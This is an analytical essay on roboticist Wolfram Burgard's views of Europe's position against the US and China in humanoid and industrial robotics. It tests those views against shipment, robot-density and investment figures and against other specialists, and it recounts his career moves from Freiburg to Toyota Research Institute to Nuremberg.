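# Wolfram Burgard on Germany's and Europe's standing against the US and China in AI and robotics

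## What Burgard has said about Europe, the US and China

Wolfram Burgard is a German computer scientist who works on mobile robots, which have to find their own way through buildings and streets. He made his name with probabilistic methods of navigation. Because a robot's sensors are never exact, the robot keeps a probability for each possible position and revises these with every new measurement. In 2012 his robot Obelix drove itself through the centre of Freiburg, a trip described in the University of Freiburg's *Humans learn* (2017). Burgard co-wrote the textbook *Probabilistic Robotics* (2005), won the Leibniz Prize, Germany's most prestigious research award, in 2009, and is a past president of the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. He was a professor in Freiburg for two decades and worked for the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), the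 Japanese carmaker's research company in California. On 1 February 2022 he became a founding chair at the University of Technology Nuremberg (UTN), a new Bavarian state university, with the job of building up a department, according to the university's *Background Information* (2026).

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually an arm, that does factory work such as welding or assembly. It repeats well-understood movements in controlled surroundings and so needs little sensing, according to slides from the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), the German computer scientists' association. A humanoid robot has roughly human form, usually with two arms and two legs. People designed the modern world for human bodies, and the Science Media Center's *Stand der Robotikforschung in Deutschland und Europa*, written for journalists, describes the hope that a robot shaped like a person will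 cope in it more easily. Embodied AI, also called embodied intelligence, is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot or vehicle. In *The Challenges to Realize Embodied AI/Physical AI*, the abstract of a talk in Beijing, Burgard (2025) traced the main difficulty to imperfect sensors and actuators (the motors and joints that move a robot), which mean the machine must cope with uncertainty.

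Most of Burgard's praise for Europe concerns its engineers and its conventional machinery. His worry is about humanoids and embodied AI. He has voiced both in short answers to interviewers, often to questions about something else, and the argument has to be pieced together from them. It runs roughly like this:

1. People in the US, Japan and China are more hopeful about robots or new technology than Europeans are.
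2. The humanoid robots on show in Beijing are better than anything he has seen in Europe.
3. Such robots are very expensive to develop. The US and China put up the money once a technology's uses are clear, while Europeans hang back.
4. Europe has highly skilled engineers and excellent machinery to build on.
5. Therefore Europe should respond faster and with more optimism, though catching up will be hard.

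Burgard's remarks on attitude and production date from 2019. Nearly everything else comes from a single conversation in August 2024, so this account of his views depends heavily on how one reads a few sentences from that conversation.

### Attitudes

In June 2019 Burgard was the local organiser of Robotics: Science and Systems, an international conference in Freiburg that drew more than 450 researchers. The university's online magazine interviewed him for the occasion. In *At the Top Level*, Scherger (2019) asked him whether talk of future robots met with enthusiasm or reservations. Burgard said it met with both. Some people would be happy to have a robot clean the kitchen, while others feared for jobs or expected a colder world with more machines and less human contact. His "impression" was that people in the US or Japan more often see robots as a help and are on the whole more positive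 about them than Europeans. He cited no survey and did not include China in the comparison.

In October 2022, the company magazine of Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts, asked Burgard whether films and dystopian fiction had too much influence on the public's idea of robots. In Steinke's *A world of work with mixed robo-human teams* (2022), he replied that they had considerable influence, that robots are rarely the good guys in them, and that "especially in Europe" this "probably" adds to a somewhat negative image. This is a weak explanation of why Europe differs from the US, since many of the best-known films about murderous robots are American and Americans watch them too. Burgard did not say why the same stories would do more damage in Europe. He did say that some fear is understandable, because nobody can know in advance how an innovation will change their own life.

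Burgard made his strongest comparison during his visit to the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2024. In *Interview with Roboticist Wolfram Burgard*, published by the Chinese technology outlet Jazzyear on 30 August, Tian (2024) asked him how Europe's robotics industry and research compared with those of China and the United States. Burgard called China and the US "more aggressive" and spoke of a palpable enthusiasm for technological advance. He said Europeans tend to be "more pessimistic and reluctant". He later said he hoped Europe would become more open to innovation, as he had observed in China.

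Between 2019 and 2024, China replaced Japan in Burgard's comparison, and the subject also changed. In 2019 he was describing how ordinary people feel about robots, whereas in 2024 he was answering a question about an industry and its researchers, and he moved straight on to investment. Public attitudes and the state of the industry can differ, since a public that dislikes the idea of robots may still have factories full of them, and households may buy a useful machine whatever they think of robots in general. Burgard himself told Tian that he has owned a robot lawnmower for years, that his lawn looks much better for it, and that few people in Germany are available to do such work. That is a reason to expect demand for robots in a country he considers wary of them.

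These are personal impressions, but they have some value because Burgard has worked in Germany and California and has been going to the Beijing conference for years. His Freiburg research cluster, BrainLinks-BrainTools, reported that he opened the fifth conference as president of the IEEE society, speaking directly after Vice Premier Liu He. The 2024 visit was his third. But the people he meets in these places are mostly roboticists, officials and exhibitors, who are likely to be enthusiasts in any country. As a guest talking to a Chinese journalist at a Chinese trade fair, he also had some reason to be generous about China.

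### What he saw in Beijing

He was more concrete about hardware. He told Tian that he was impressed by the number and quality of capable humanoid robots at the 2024 conference, that he had not seen anything like it in Europe, and that not many companies were building robots that capable. He said that a few years earlier, the humanoids at such exhibitions hung from the ceiling on ropes while a student stood by in case of malfunction. Now many of them walked around unsupervised, and continuous backflips, once unimaginable, had become possible.

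Tian objected that many of the robots in the hall still had a rope on their back and a human guiding them. Burgard conceded this but said the field was getting away from it. An exhibition shows machines at their best, on a flat floor, doing what their makers have rehearsed. It is decent evidence that a country's firms can build agile robots, but much weaker evidence that those robots can do useful work.

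Burgard said the hardware of the robots he admired might be advanced, but their intelligence still had room for improvement. So the lead he grants China is mainly in hardware. The robots relied mostly on cameras and on LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, and they lacked proper senses of touch and force. A person can judge whether a grip on an unfamiliar object will hold. To do the same, a robot needs suitable hands, and the cabling and computing power to carry information back from them. He raised touch again two years later, in August 2026, when he told the same conference that robots need models trained on touch as well as on text and images, according to the Chinese text of the talk published by Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026) on the news site DoNews.

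He is also unconvinced by the human shape for its own sake. Legs can climb stairs and take up less floor, he told Tian, but they reduce stability and force and use more battery capacity and computing power. His example of a factory job that might call for a humanoid was aircraft assembly, where people work among curves and obstacles in spaces designed around human bodies. If most factory work is unlike that, a shortage of European humanoids need not hurt European factories much in the near term. Burgard did not draw this conclusion, and his forecast of "real humanoid robots" within five to ten years is some reason to doubt it.

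### Money

The cost of developing these robots, software included, "could reach hundreds of millions of dollars", Burgard said in the same interview. He was explaining why a flexible household robot is so hard to bring to market, not comparing countries. He did not say whether he meant one company's spending or several companies' combined, and he gave no figure for European investment. He spoke about Europe's reluctance to invest in a separate answer, so linking it to this sum is an inference, though a plausible one.

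Burgard says the US and China invest significantly "once a technology matures and its applications become apparent", while Europeans often wait for things to become more evident. Taken literally, this means that all of them wait for evidence. The difference could be that Europeans demand more of it before they commit, or that they see the same evidence at the same time but take longer to act on it.

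These two diagnoses would call for different remedies. If Europeans set the bar too high, the problem is pessimism, and they would have to accept more failed bets. If they are slow to act on what they already believe, the cause may be the time it takes to raise money or get a decision through a large company, and more optimism would change little. Burgard's complaint about pessimism fits the first diagnosis, while his conclusion, "We need to respond more quickly", fits either. He may well have meant some of both, and he probably didn't expect anyone to analyze a short interview answer this closely.

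### Production

Burgard has been most consistent about manufacturing. Asked in 2019 which use of AI would most change everyday life, he told Scherger that people would interact with machines far more through cameras and speech. He added that it was extremely important for Germany to push ahead in automating production "because other nations aren't hanging about", but did not name those nations.

In July 2022 Bavaria made Burgard one of its first Professors of Excellence, an award meant to attract leading researchers. In the press release from the University of Technology Nuremberg, he said that Germany's strength lies in its production facilities, that the country must stay ahead to compete internationally, and that it needs more intelligent machines and robots "with a low instruction threshold", meaning robots that workers can set to new tasks without specialist programming. He gave his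 reason in *Train robots in the real world*, a column for the AI newsletter The Batch, where he wrote that there are not enough programmers for all the robots and all the tasks they could do. Programming a conventional industrial robot is worthwhile when it repeats one movement for years, but can cost more than the robot saves if the task changes every week.

By 2024 he thought that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had made this goal easier to reach. He told Tian that such a model, when asked how to pick up a doll, may suggest finding the torso first, then the arms and legs, and not grabbing the head. A vacuum-cleaning robot could learn from it to leave jewellery alone and clean up crumbs. Engineers once had to supply such knowledge through complex programming and training, but the models provide some of it "zero-shot", without training for the specific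 task.

In the Schaeffler interview, Burgard said that a key prerequisite for acceptance is that robots be easy to instruct and understand. This complicates the first premise of his argument, because it means that attitudes depend partly on how good the robots are. Europeans may be unenthusiastic about robots partly because the ones they have used were awkward to operate. If so, good engineering would do more to make them optimistic than urging them to be.

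In a 2024 interview, Tian suggested to Burgard that Europeans excel at theory and basic research, while American and Chinese companies are better at commercialising the results. "That's true," said Burgard, but he immediately stressed a practical strength, saying that Germans and other Europeans had produced outstanding machinery in many industries and that nobody should underestimate this advantage.

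In July 2022 Burgard said Germany had to "stay ahead", but in August 2024 he said Europe faced a significant challenge in "catching up". He may have become more worried, and what he saw in Beijing would explain it. The occasions also differed, and people tend to speak confidently at a state award ceremony. Still, the two statements are compatible, because the first is about production and the second is about embodied intelligence and hardware development, and a country can lead in one while trailing in the other. Neither shows how much an advantage in conventional machinery helps a latecomer in humanoids, though his argument depends on it helping a lot.

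### From attitude to speed

The weakest part of Burgard's argument is the causal link between European pessimism and European slowness. He mentions the two together and leaves the listener to connect them. The most helpful evidence would be a European company that could have built a competitive humanoid but lost its nerve, and he offers no such case. State support is another possible explanation. *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes the national policies and funds with which China promotes robotics. Burgard did not mention state support when he compared the regions in 2024. If it accounts for much of the difference, Europeans could become more optimistic and still fall behind.

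He also says little about remedies. In the 2019, 2022 and 2024 interviews, he names no law he would repeal or programme he would fund, and he does not say whether governments, companies or investors should act first. He treats Europe as a single block, apart from his remarks about German production.

He may have gone further in August 2025, when he was back at the Beijing conference and spoke to Fabian Peltsch of China.Table, a German news service on China. Table.Media's *Robotics expert* (2025) has the headline quotation "It's not just a passing storm", which suggests that he expects the boom to last. Its summary says the interview covers the hype about humanoid robots, the opportunities and risks of the technology, and the politics of Sino-German cooperation. Neither the headline nor the summary indicates where he stands on the politics.

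Burgard's August 2026 talk on household robots comes closest to a list of recommendations. In Yang's text, he says that truly successful robots for homes and workplaces are still several years away and require a different way of thinking from the industrial robots of the past. He wants investment in hardware, embodied robots and data, and he proposes an internet of robots, in which machines around the world would feed their experience into a common model that improves all of them. He presented this as a long joint effort for the whole field and did not compare Europe with China or the US.

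## How his assessment compares with the figures and with other specialists

When Burgard compared Europe with China and the US in August 2024, hardly anyone was buying humanoid robots. The market researcher IDC put worldwide shipments in 2025 at about 18,000, up 508% on the year before, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). That implies only about 3,000 in 2024. There is now much more evidence about his claim than he had then. Most specialists agree that Europe has fallen behind in humanoids, but they disagree about whether the problem extends beyond humanoids, what causes it, and how much Europe's manufacturing experience will help.

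### Is Europe behind in robots, or only in humanoids?

Zvenyhorodskyi (2026) argues in *Europe Is Falling Behind in General-Purpose Robotics*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that Europe trails in complete robots run by advanced AI models. He still counts it as a world leader in key components, particularly actuators. This is close to Burgard's view. Science|Business' *Robotics should drive Europe’s resilience strategy* (2026), an opinion piece by a robotics researcher, a member of the European Parliament and an official of the European Innovation Council, is more pessimistic. It describes a "steady erosion" of the whole European robotics industry, with a shrinking market share and foreign buyers taking over its best companies. Rodion Shishkov, who founded the European construction-robot company All3, thinks people are counting the wrong machines. He told Crowcroft,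 in *Is Europe losing the robotics race to China, and does it matter?*, that anyone with a huge hole to dig needs an excavator, not a humanoid with a spade.

China clearly leads in humanoid robots, but the exact size of its lead is unknown. Ngo (2026) reports in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* that the research firm Omdia counted roughly 13,000 humanoids worldwide for 2025, about 5,000 fewer than IDC. Crowcroft puts China's share of deliveries at 87%, and MERICS puts Chinese production at 12,800, or about 90% of the world's total.

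The counts for the first half of 2026 are even further apart. The lowest is from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, cited in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), and the next lowest is from Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) both report IDC's count but give different shares for China. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's figure. The highest count is from a report presented at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 and compiled, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*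 (2026), by the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100.

| Compiler | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 worldwide | 97% |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 worldwide | at least 86% (five largest makers, all Chinese) |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 worldwide | 77.9% or 95% |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone | almost all |
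| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 from China alone | 97% |

IDC's lower share may count robots delivered in China, and its higher share robots built by Chinese firms. The committee's figure is harder to explain because it implies a world total of just over 41,000, nearly twice Counterpoint's. A looser definition of a humanoid, such as one that includes machines on wheels, could explain part of the difference, but neither Tao and Zhang nor the city of Beijing's account of the conference gives a definition. The 40,000 is best treated as an upper bound, because the committee has an interest in reporting a large number.

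If Smart Analytics Global is right, all makers outside China together shipped fewer than 600 humanoids in six months. Burgard grouped the US with China as the more aggressive competitors, but the US is much closer to Europe in units shipped. Its strength is in technology. Zvenyhorodskyi ranks Tesla's and Figure AI's robots among the most capable, and American companies supply the processors.

Most of these robots don't do factory work yet. According to Counterpoint Research, entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Manufacturing accounted for 13%, or about 2,900 robots. According to MERICS, the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. IDC estimates that the whole humanoid market brought in about $440 million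 in 2025. ABB Robotics, a European maker of conventional robots, had revenue of over €2.3 billion in 2024. The Science|Business piece criticises Europe for doing nothing when the Japanese company SoftBank bought into ABB Robotics.

Germany looks strongest in conventional robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, Germany had 449 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024, the US 307 and China 166. Germany ranked third in the world and China 22nd. China's factories have by far the most robots, about 2 million, but they also employ so many people that their robot density is low. China's density is based on recently updated employment data, so it depends as much on how statisticians count workers as on how firms use robots. It rose 17% in a year, while Germany's has risen 5% a year since 2019. If both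 rates continued, China would catch up in about nine years.

Density reflects the robots that factories have accumulated over many years. Europe compares much worse on new installations. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that installations in 2025 rose 20% to 354,000 in China and 12% to almost 38,500 in the US, but fell 8% to fewer than 25,000 in Germany. Installations in the EU as a whole fell 11%, as Popa (2026) reported in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. That title quotes the federation's president, Jane Heffner, and understates the decline.

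So the gap extends beyond humanoids, though Germany still has more robots per worker than the US or China. Burgard's 2022 remark that Germany must "stay ahead" in production was reasonable given the density figures, though the installation figures support it less well. His impression of Chinese humanoids has held up well, but some of the details are out of date. He said in 2024 that not many companies were building such capable robots, and China's planning agency now counts around 150 humanoid makers, of very uneven quality.

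How much the humanoid gap matters depends on whether these machines become useful at work. The best measure of this is repeat orders from factories that have finished a trial and pay the full price. Airbus has signed a deal to use humanoids from the Chinese company UBTech on its production lines, according to Zvenyhorodskyi. In 2024, Burgard had named aircraft assembly as a job that might suit a humanoid. If Airbus keeps buying them, it would show that he was right about this use and that a Chinese company had won the business.

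### Is the cause attitude, or capital, supply chains and demand?

Burgard attributes Europe's slowness largely to pessimism. The executive closest to his view is Christoph Schell of KUKA, a German industrial robot maker that the Chinese appliance company Midea acquired in 2016. In a Bloomberg interview reported in Business Chief's *Why KUKA's CEO Thinks European Markets are Behind on AI*, Schell said factories remain unconnected and make poor use of their data because of old systems and a reluctance to change. He said many German companies, especially in the car industry, "still believe this is just a temporary thing".

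Schell sells robots, so he has a commercial interest in customers being bolder. But he also said that too many European firms are competing for too few orders, and that some are desperate enough to give up 20% or 30% of their gross margin. Boldness would not solve this problem, because manufacturers short of orders have little reason to buy robots. American tariffs also encourage companies to manufacture in the US, and KUKA is putting the US and Asia first in its own investments.

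Zvenyhorodskyi emphasises rigid labour rules and a lack of private capital, which he thinks will drive companies abroad. The four German professors at the Science Media Center briefing in March 2026 were also mostly concerned with money. Oliver Brock of the Technical University of Berlin said German research was first-rate, but he doubted that Germany was making the "serious investments" its competitors make, by which he meant spending on a comparable scale without putting everything into one technology. Angela Schöllig of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) wanted faster innovation, less bureaucracy and more venture capital. Stefanie Speidel, who works on surgical robots in Dresden, also cited fragmented data and the difficulty of combining strict safety rules with speed.

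Tamim Asfour, who builds humanoids in Karlsruhe, said China had invested 100 billion in humanoid robotics alone over five years, while Germany's federal Hightech Agenda provides €18 billion until 2029 for all the technologies it covers. He named no source or currency for the Chinese figure, and it is probably too high or covers much more than humanoids. MERICS describes a new national venture fund with three regional funds, worth about €120 billion, but that money has to last 20 years, an average of €6 billion a year, and cover many emerging technologies besides robotics. If Asfour meant euros, his figure would be €20 billion a year for a product with worldwide sales of $440 million in 2025.

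Even so, the gap in private funding is probably real. Shishkov told Crowcroft that he has to fight for tens of millions of euros, while a similar American company can raise billions with the same effort. He is an interested party and probably exaggerates, but Asfour also said that Tesla and Figure are putting billions into humanoids. In China, 46 robotics-related companies were waiting to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). German robotics companies can evidently attract investors too. TUM's *RobCo* (2026) announced that RobCo, a six-year-old Munich robotics company, had become a "unicorn", a start-up worth at least a billion dollars.

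Much of China's price advantage comes from its supply chains. According to MERICS, Chinese electric-car makers already buy batteries, cameras, laser sensors and motors in bulk, and humanoids need the same parts. A G1 from Unitree, one of China's two largest humanoid makers, costs around €11,650, compared with an estimated €25,800 for Tesla's Optimus, although the G1 is a small model that sells mainly to researchers. Some Chinese local governments also pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects or subsidise purchases of humanoids. A European company that was equally optimistic would still lack these suppliers and subsidised customers.

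Opinion surveys support Burgard's comparison of attitudes for China, but they give no sign that Americans are more hopeful than Europeans. In a 2024 Ipsos poll reported in Stanford University's *AI Index 2025*, 83% of respondents in China said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Only 39% said so in the US, about the same as the 36% in the Netherlands. Between 2022 and 2024, that share rose by ten percentage points in Germany and by four in the US. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, tied with Italy for the highest share among 25 countries. These polls asked about AI in general, not robots, and Ipsos's online respondents in China are more urban and educated than the population as a whole.

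Chinese optimism has limits too. MERICS reports growing public anxiety about jobs, amid estimates that robots could replace at least 70% of China's manufacturing workers. Curiosity about robots is still high. The August 2026 World Robot Conference drew 557,000 visits, more than twice as many as the previous one, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026).

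Americans are as wary of AI as many Europeans, yet American investors spend enormous sums on it, which counts against the idea that public optimism drives investment. A few thousand people with access to capital can invest on this scale without the rest of the country's approval. If Burgard was talking about investors and managers, the polls do not test his claim, and his view is close to that of Asfour, who wants European industry to take more risks, since willingness to take risks is also an attitude. The disagreement is then about whether European investors are too timid or are responding sensibly to small markets, slow rules and weak demand.

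To test whether European investors are too timid, one could compare what they and American investors offer similar robotics companies with similar customers. If the Europeans consistently offered less, even to firms that sell mainly in the US, timidity would be a good explanation. If the difference disappeared for those firms, the problem would lie in the European market. Shishkov's complaint suggests timidity, but it is one founder's experience.

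Burgard's claim that China and the US invest heavily once a technology's applications become apparent looks wrong, at least for China. Chinese companies have built tens of thousands of humanoids, which are still used largely for dancing, research and collecting data. MERICS describes a price war among companies that are burning money, and cites a Chinese estimate that a humanoid would have to cost about 160,000 yuan to pay for itself within two years, while industrial models cost 300,000 to 500,000. China's planning agency has warned of overcapacity. European caution may therefore have saved some money, but it could prove expensive if the survivors of the price war go on to dominate the market, as MERICS thinks Chinese electric-car makers are about to do.

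### Is industrial know-how an advantage in AI?

Thomas Saueressig, a board member of the German software company SAP, thinks that AI for industry is where Europe can "succeed big time". He told Reeves (2026), in *Europe should focus on industrial AI, SAP says*, that European companies know how factories work and own the data from them. They can use both, he said, to train smaller models for specific jobs, such as drawing up construction plans or optimising the wiring in a device, without competing with the largest American language models. SAP sells software to these companies and would benefit if he were right. Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, made the more modest claim that nobody can yet say Europe has lost the race.

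Saueressig's argument has two problems. First, as Schell pointed out, many European factories make poor use of their data. Knowledge in experienced workers' heads or in unconnected machines cannot train a model. Second, robots need a kind of data that factories have mostly never collected. Schöllig gave the example of a person picking up a cup, where video does not record how it felt. Brock warned that quantity alone would not help, because a thousand people demonstrating the same task produce nearly the same data a thousand times and leave out the unusual cases where things go wrong. Data from an industrial arm that has made the same weld for ten years has a similar limitation.

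Germany has started to produce the missing data. In October 2026 TUM opened its RoboGym, which starts with around 100 humanoid and service robots in 48 training cells (TUM, 2026). TUM runs it at Munich airport with a Swabian robotics company (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, *«Fitnessstudio» für Roboter am Münchner Flughafen eröffnet*, 2026). People teach the robots industrial and logistics tasks by demonstrating them, steering the robots remotely and using simulation (Ilina, *Gamer, Handwerker, Ingenieure*, 2026). The Swabian company Neura Robotics also plans a training centre in Aachen (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Neura Robotics in Metzingen*).

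RoboGym is a sensible thing to build, but China was already doing the same. MERICS mentions large training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei that coordinate data for start-ups, and AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, has its own. RoboGym is unlikely to have more robots than its Chinese counterparts. If Brock is right about variety, its best chance is to get difficult and unusual tasks from German manufacturers, which would make use of their industrial know-how. Those companies would have to be willing to share problems they may regard as trade secrets. China's manufacturers, which run more industrial robots than those of any other country, also have plenty of tasks to offer.

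China's own weakness is in software and chips. According to MERICS, most major Chinese robot makers use products from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia's Jetson modules serve as the robot's onboard computer, and its Isaac software lets developers train a robot in simulation before testing the real machine. Unitree, UBTech, AgiBot and Galbot were among the first companies to receive the latest Jetson module. US export controls have so far concentrated on other chips, but Washington could extend them. Chinese firms still look to American research for the models that turn camera images and spoken instructions into movements.

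This supports Burgard's view in 2024 that the robots' bodies were ahead of their intelligence. China's weakness helps the US most and does little for Europe, which also depends on Nvidia. Even Deutsche Telekom's new industrial AI hub, which Reeves describes as an effort to reduce risky dependencies, is a joint project with Nvidia.

Europe's position is stronger in precision parts. According to MERICS, Schaeffler, whose magazine interviewed Burgard in 2022, and two Japanese firms provide 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for exact positioning. Chinese suppliers are trying to replace these three firms. Sam Baker, an investor at the venture capital firm Planet A who spent a decade working with industrial robots, told Crowcroft that expecting independence from Chinese hardware would be naive and that Europe's opportunity is in intelligence and data. Burgard and Zvenyhorodskyi emphasize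 the machinery more than he does.

Burgard's belief that excellent machinery will help Europe catch up in humanoids remains untested, because no European company yet ships enough of them to appear in the rankings. BMW's pilot in Leipzig uses two robots. Burgard's forecast of "real humanoid robots" within five to ten years also runs until at least 2029. Saueressig's claim would be easier to check. A manufacturer could train a specialised model on its own data and compare it with a general one from Nvidia or Google DeepMind on the same robot and the same job.

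## His move to Toyota, his return, and the case for Nuremberg

Burgard left Germany to work at a Toyota laboratory with a billion dollars in funding, and returned to a university in Nuremberg that did not yet have any students. The dates and sums of money help to test his complaint that Europeans are too slow and too reluctant, though they are weak evidence of how he judges the places he compares.

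### From Freiburg to California and back

Burgard writes in *Prof. Dr. Wolfram Burgard*, a page on his old department's website, that he was a professor in Freiburg from June 1999 until February 2021. Before that he ran a mobile robotics laboratory in Bonn, where his group used a robot called Rhino as a museum guide in 1997. While in Freiburg, he turned down a professorship at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, according to his research cluster, BrainLinks-BrainTools.

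He had also worked with Toyota long before he joined its institute. The University of Technology Nuremberg's *Prof. Wolfram Burgard* lists a project with Toyota Europe from 2007 to 2009 on simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which a robot maps an unfamiliar place while working out where it is on that map.

He was at TRI from 2019 until 2021, according to his speaker biography for the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL). He must have started in the first half of 2019, because he was already its vice president for automated driving technology when Scherger interviewed him that June. He still held his Freiburg chair. He described many telephone conferences across a nine-hour time difference and some early mornings, and said the arrangement was considerably more work but stimulating. An undated biography on the FinTech Awards website describes him as on leave from Freiburg, so for some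 of his time at TRI he could have returned to his professorship there.

At TRI he worked on self-driving cars and on systems that help a human driver in an emergency, such as when the car skids on black ice or the driver has not noticed an obstacle. He kept working on the same scientific problem as before, which was how robots and cars can cope with imperfect sensors and actuators. He lectured on it at Rice University in Houston in February 2020, as the Toyota Research Institute (2020) reported. He spoke about it again in Beijing five years later.

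He gave up the Freiburg chair in February 2021, left TRI at some point that year and started in Nuremberg on 1 February 2022. Scherger asked him how he managed two jobs, but not why he had taken the second. When the University of Technology Nuremberg (2022) announced his appointment, he explained what he liked about the new university but gave no reason for leaving California. With no stated motive for either move, it would be a mistake to treat them as his judgement on Europe.

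Neither the announcement nor the Bavarian science ministry's July 2022 press release about him mentions Toyota. Both describe him as coming from Freiburg. The omission is a little odd, because the ministry was promoting a programme to attract internationally sought-after researchers, and a vice president from California would have been a good advertisement for it.

TRI is also an awkward example of American boldness, because Toyota, a Japanese carmaker, set it up and paid for it. Toyota evidently thought California was a good place to do AI research, which counts more in favour of American talent than of American investors.

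### What Nuremberg offered

Bavaria founded UTN, its first new state university since 1978, on 1 January 2021. The university has departments instead of faculties to make it easier for researchers to work across subjects, and every student takes some courses in the humanities and social sciences, according to UTN (2025).

When he was appointed, Burgard called the combination of technical studies and humanities "the prerequisite" for meeting the future needs of employers and researchers. In a public lecture at Nuremberg's old city hall in March 2022, he said that researchers would have to put AI and robotics "in a sociological context". The University of Technology Nuremberg reported that he wanted Nuremberg to become one of Germany's leading centres for such work.

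A leading place in Germany is a much smaller ambition than catching up with the US or China. It is also a different remedy from the speed and optimism he called for in 2024, but the two could be compatible. He told Schaeffler's magazine in 2022 that people accept robots more readily when they can understand and instruct them. If so, engineers who have studied how people live and work may build robots that more people want. This is unlikely to make anybody faster in the short run, though, because studying sociology leaves robotics students less time for robotics.

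The Bavarian government had the simpler aim of hiring famous researchers. Its research and technology spending programme, the Hightech Agenda Bavaria, pays for the Professorships of Excellence, including Burgard's. Each is worth up to €5 million over five years on top of the professor's post, and the state set aside about €43 million for the professorships from 2021 to 2023, according to its press release *Bayerisches Spitzenprofessurenprogramm* (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2022). Markus Blume, the science minister, expected Burgard's research to contribute to autonomous driving and intelligent production, and hoped he would link up Bavaria's existing robotics groups.

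The programme accepts candidates from Germany or abroad, so it can meet its own goals by moving a professor from one German state to another, which helps Bavaria but not Germany's standing against the US. Whether Burgard's appointment was a gain for Germany depends on what he would have done otherwise. If he had still been on leave from Freiburg, he might have returned there anyway. But he had given up that chair a year earlier, which is some reason to think Bavaria's offer made a difference.

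In September 2022 Burgard won the innovation category of the German AI Award, a €35,000 prize from the newspaper WELT. The jury's president, Chris Boos, called him a "shining example of an AI pioneer to strengthen our position in Europe", according to the University of Technology Nuremberg. Boos also praised his "personal courage" in becoming a founding chair in Nuremberg, "an awe-inspiring decision". Praising the move as courageous implies that Nuremberg was a riskier choice than a university like Stanford.

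### Comparing the money

Burgard has had large grants by the standards of a German professor. The University of Freiburg reported that the European Research Council grant he won in 2010 gave him €2.5 million over five years. TRI had far more funding, which Toyota (2016) described as "an initial five-year, $1 billion investment". Toyota had announced the institute in November 2015, so Burgard arrived in about its fourth year.

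| Funding | Amount over five years | Average per year | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Research Council grant | €2.5 million | €0.5 million | one research project in Freiburg |
| Professorship of Excellence | up to €5 million | up to €1 million | Burgard's research at UTN, on top of his post |
| Toyota's initial investment in TRI | $1 billion | $200 million | a whole institute |

Toyota's yearly spending of $200 million was roughly 200 times the most Burgard could get from the Professorship of Excellence, but this ratio is a bad measure of how much more America offers a roboticist. The money was Japanese, and Burgard did not have all of it to spend. Toyota's billion had to support research facilities in Silicon Valley and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a leadership team that included the former head of Google's robotics division, as described in Robohub's *Toyota Research gets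 Kuffner, and Google gets Brondmo* (2016). The institute's remit also went well beyond driving, to indoor robots and the use of AI in scientific discovery. The two German and European awards supported one professor's research, and the state paid for the post separately.

A single professor may not be able to use much more money anyway. Burgard joked in 2017 that the European grant had almost seemed "a bit too much" for him, because he had just won the Leibniz Prize and spending research money well is a lot of work. He used the grant to teach a robot to navigate forest paths on the Schauinsland, a mountain near Freiburg. His team took many thousands of pictures of the route in different seasons and at different times of day. When the robot still got lost, sometimes because a winter view of one spot was missing, the team worked out where it had gone wrong and added the pictures it needed. In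 2015 it drove itself from a car park to the observation tower at the summit.

Half a million euros a year was enough for that, but it would not have been enough for what Toyota wanted. Gill Pratt, TRI's chief executive, said in 2016 that full autonomy would require "trillion-mile reliability", a million times better than what the industry was then measuring. A university group can show that a method works on one mountain, but developing it into a product that almost never fails takes an organisation with far more people and test vehicles. Raising professors' grants would do little to close that gap.

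It is fairer to compare TRI with UTN as a whole. In December 2025 the budget committee of Bavaria's parliament approved four new buildings for the campus, and Blume put the measures at over €300 million, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Startschuss für Bau-Offensive an der Technischen Universität Nürnberg* (2025). That sum covers only the first stage of construction. So Bavaria is prepared to spend on roughly Toyota's scale, although on a university that covers many subjects and will take much longer to build.

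### What UTN has achieved so far

The University of Technology Nuremberg (UTN) welcomed its first eight students in October 2023, according to its *Milestones*. By November 2025 it had about 150 students and 18 professors, out of an eventual 6,000 and 200, according to government figures in the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Bericht aus der Kabinettssitzung vom 18. November 2025* (2025). After nearly five years, the university had 2.5% of its planned students and 9% of its planned professors.

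The student figure is low partly because UTN has so far offered only master's degrees. The University of Technology Nuremberg's *Anniversary 2026* gives winter 2027/28 as the planned start of the first bachelor's programme. A lack of demand does not seem to be the problem, since the government counted more than 1,300 applications for winter 2025/26, when about 80 students started.

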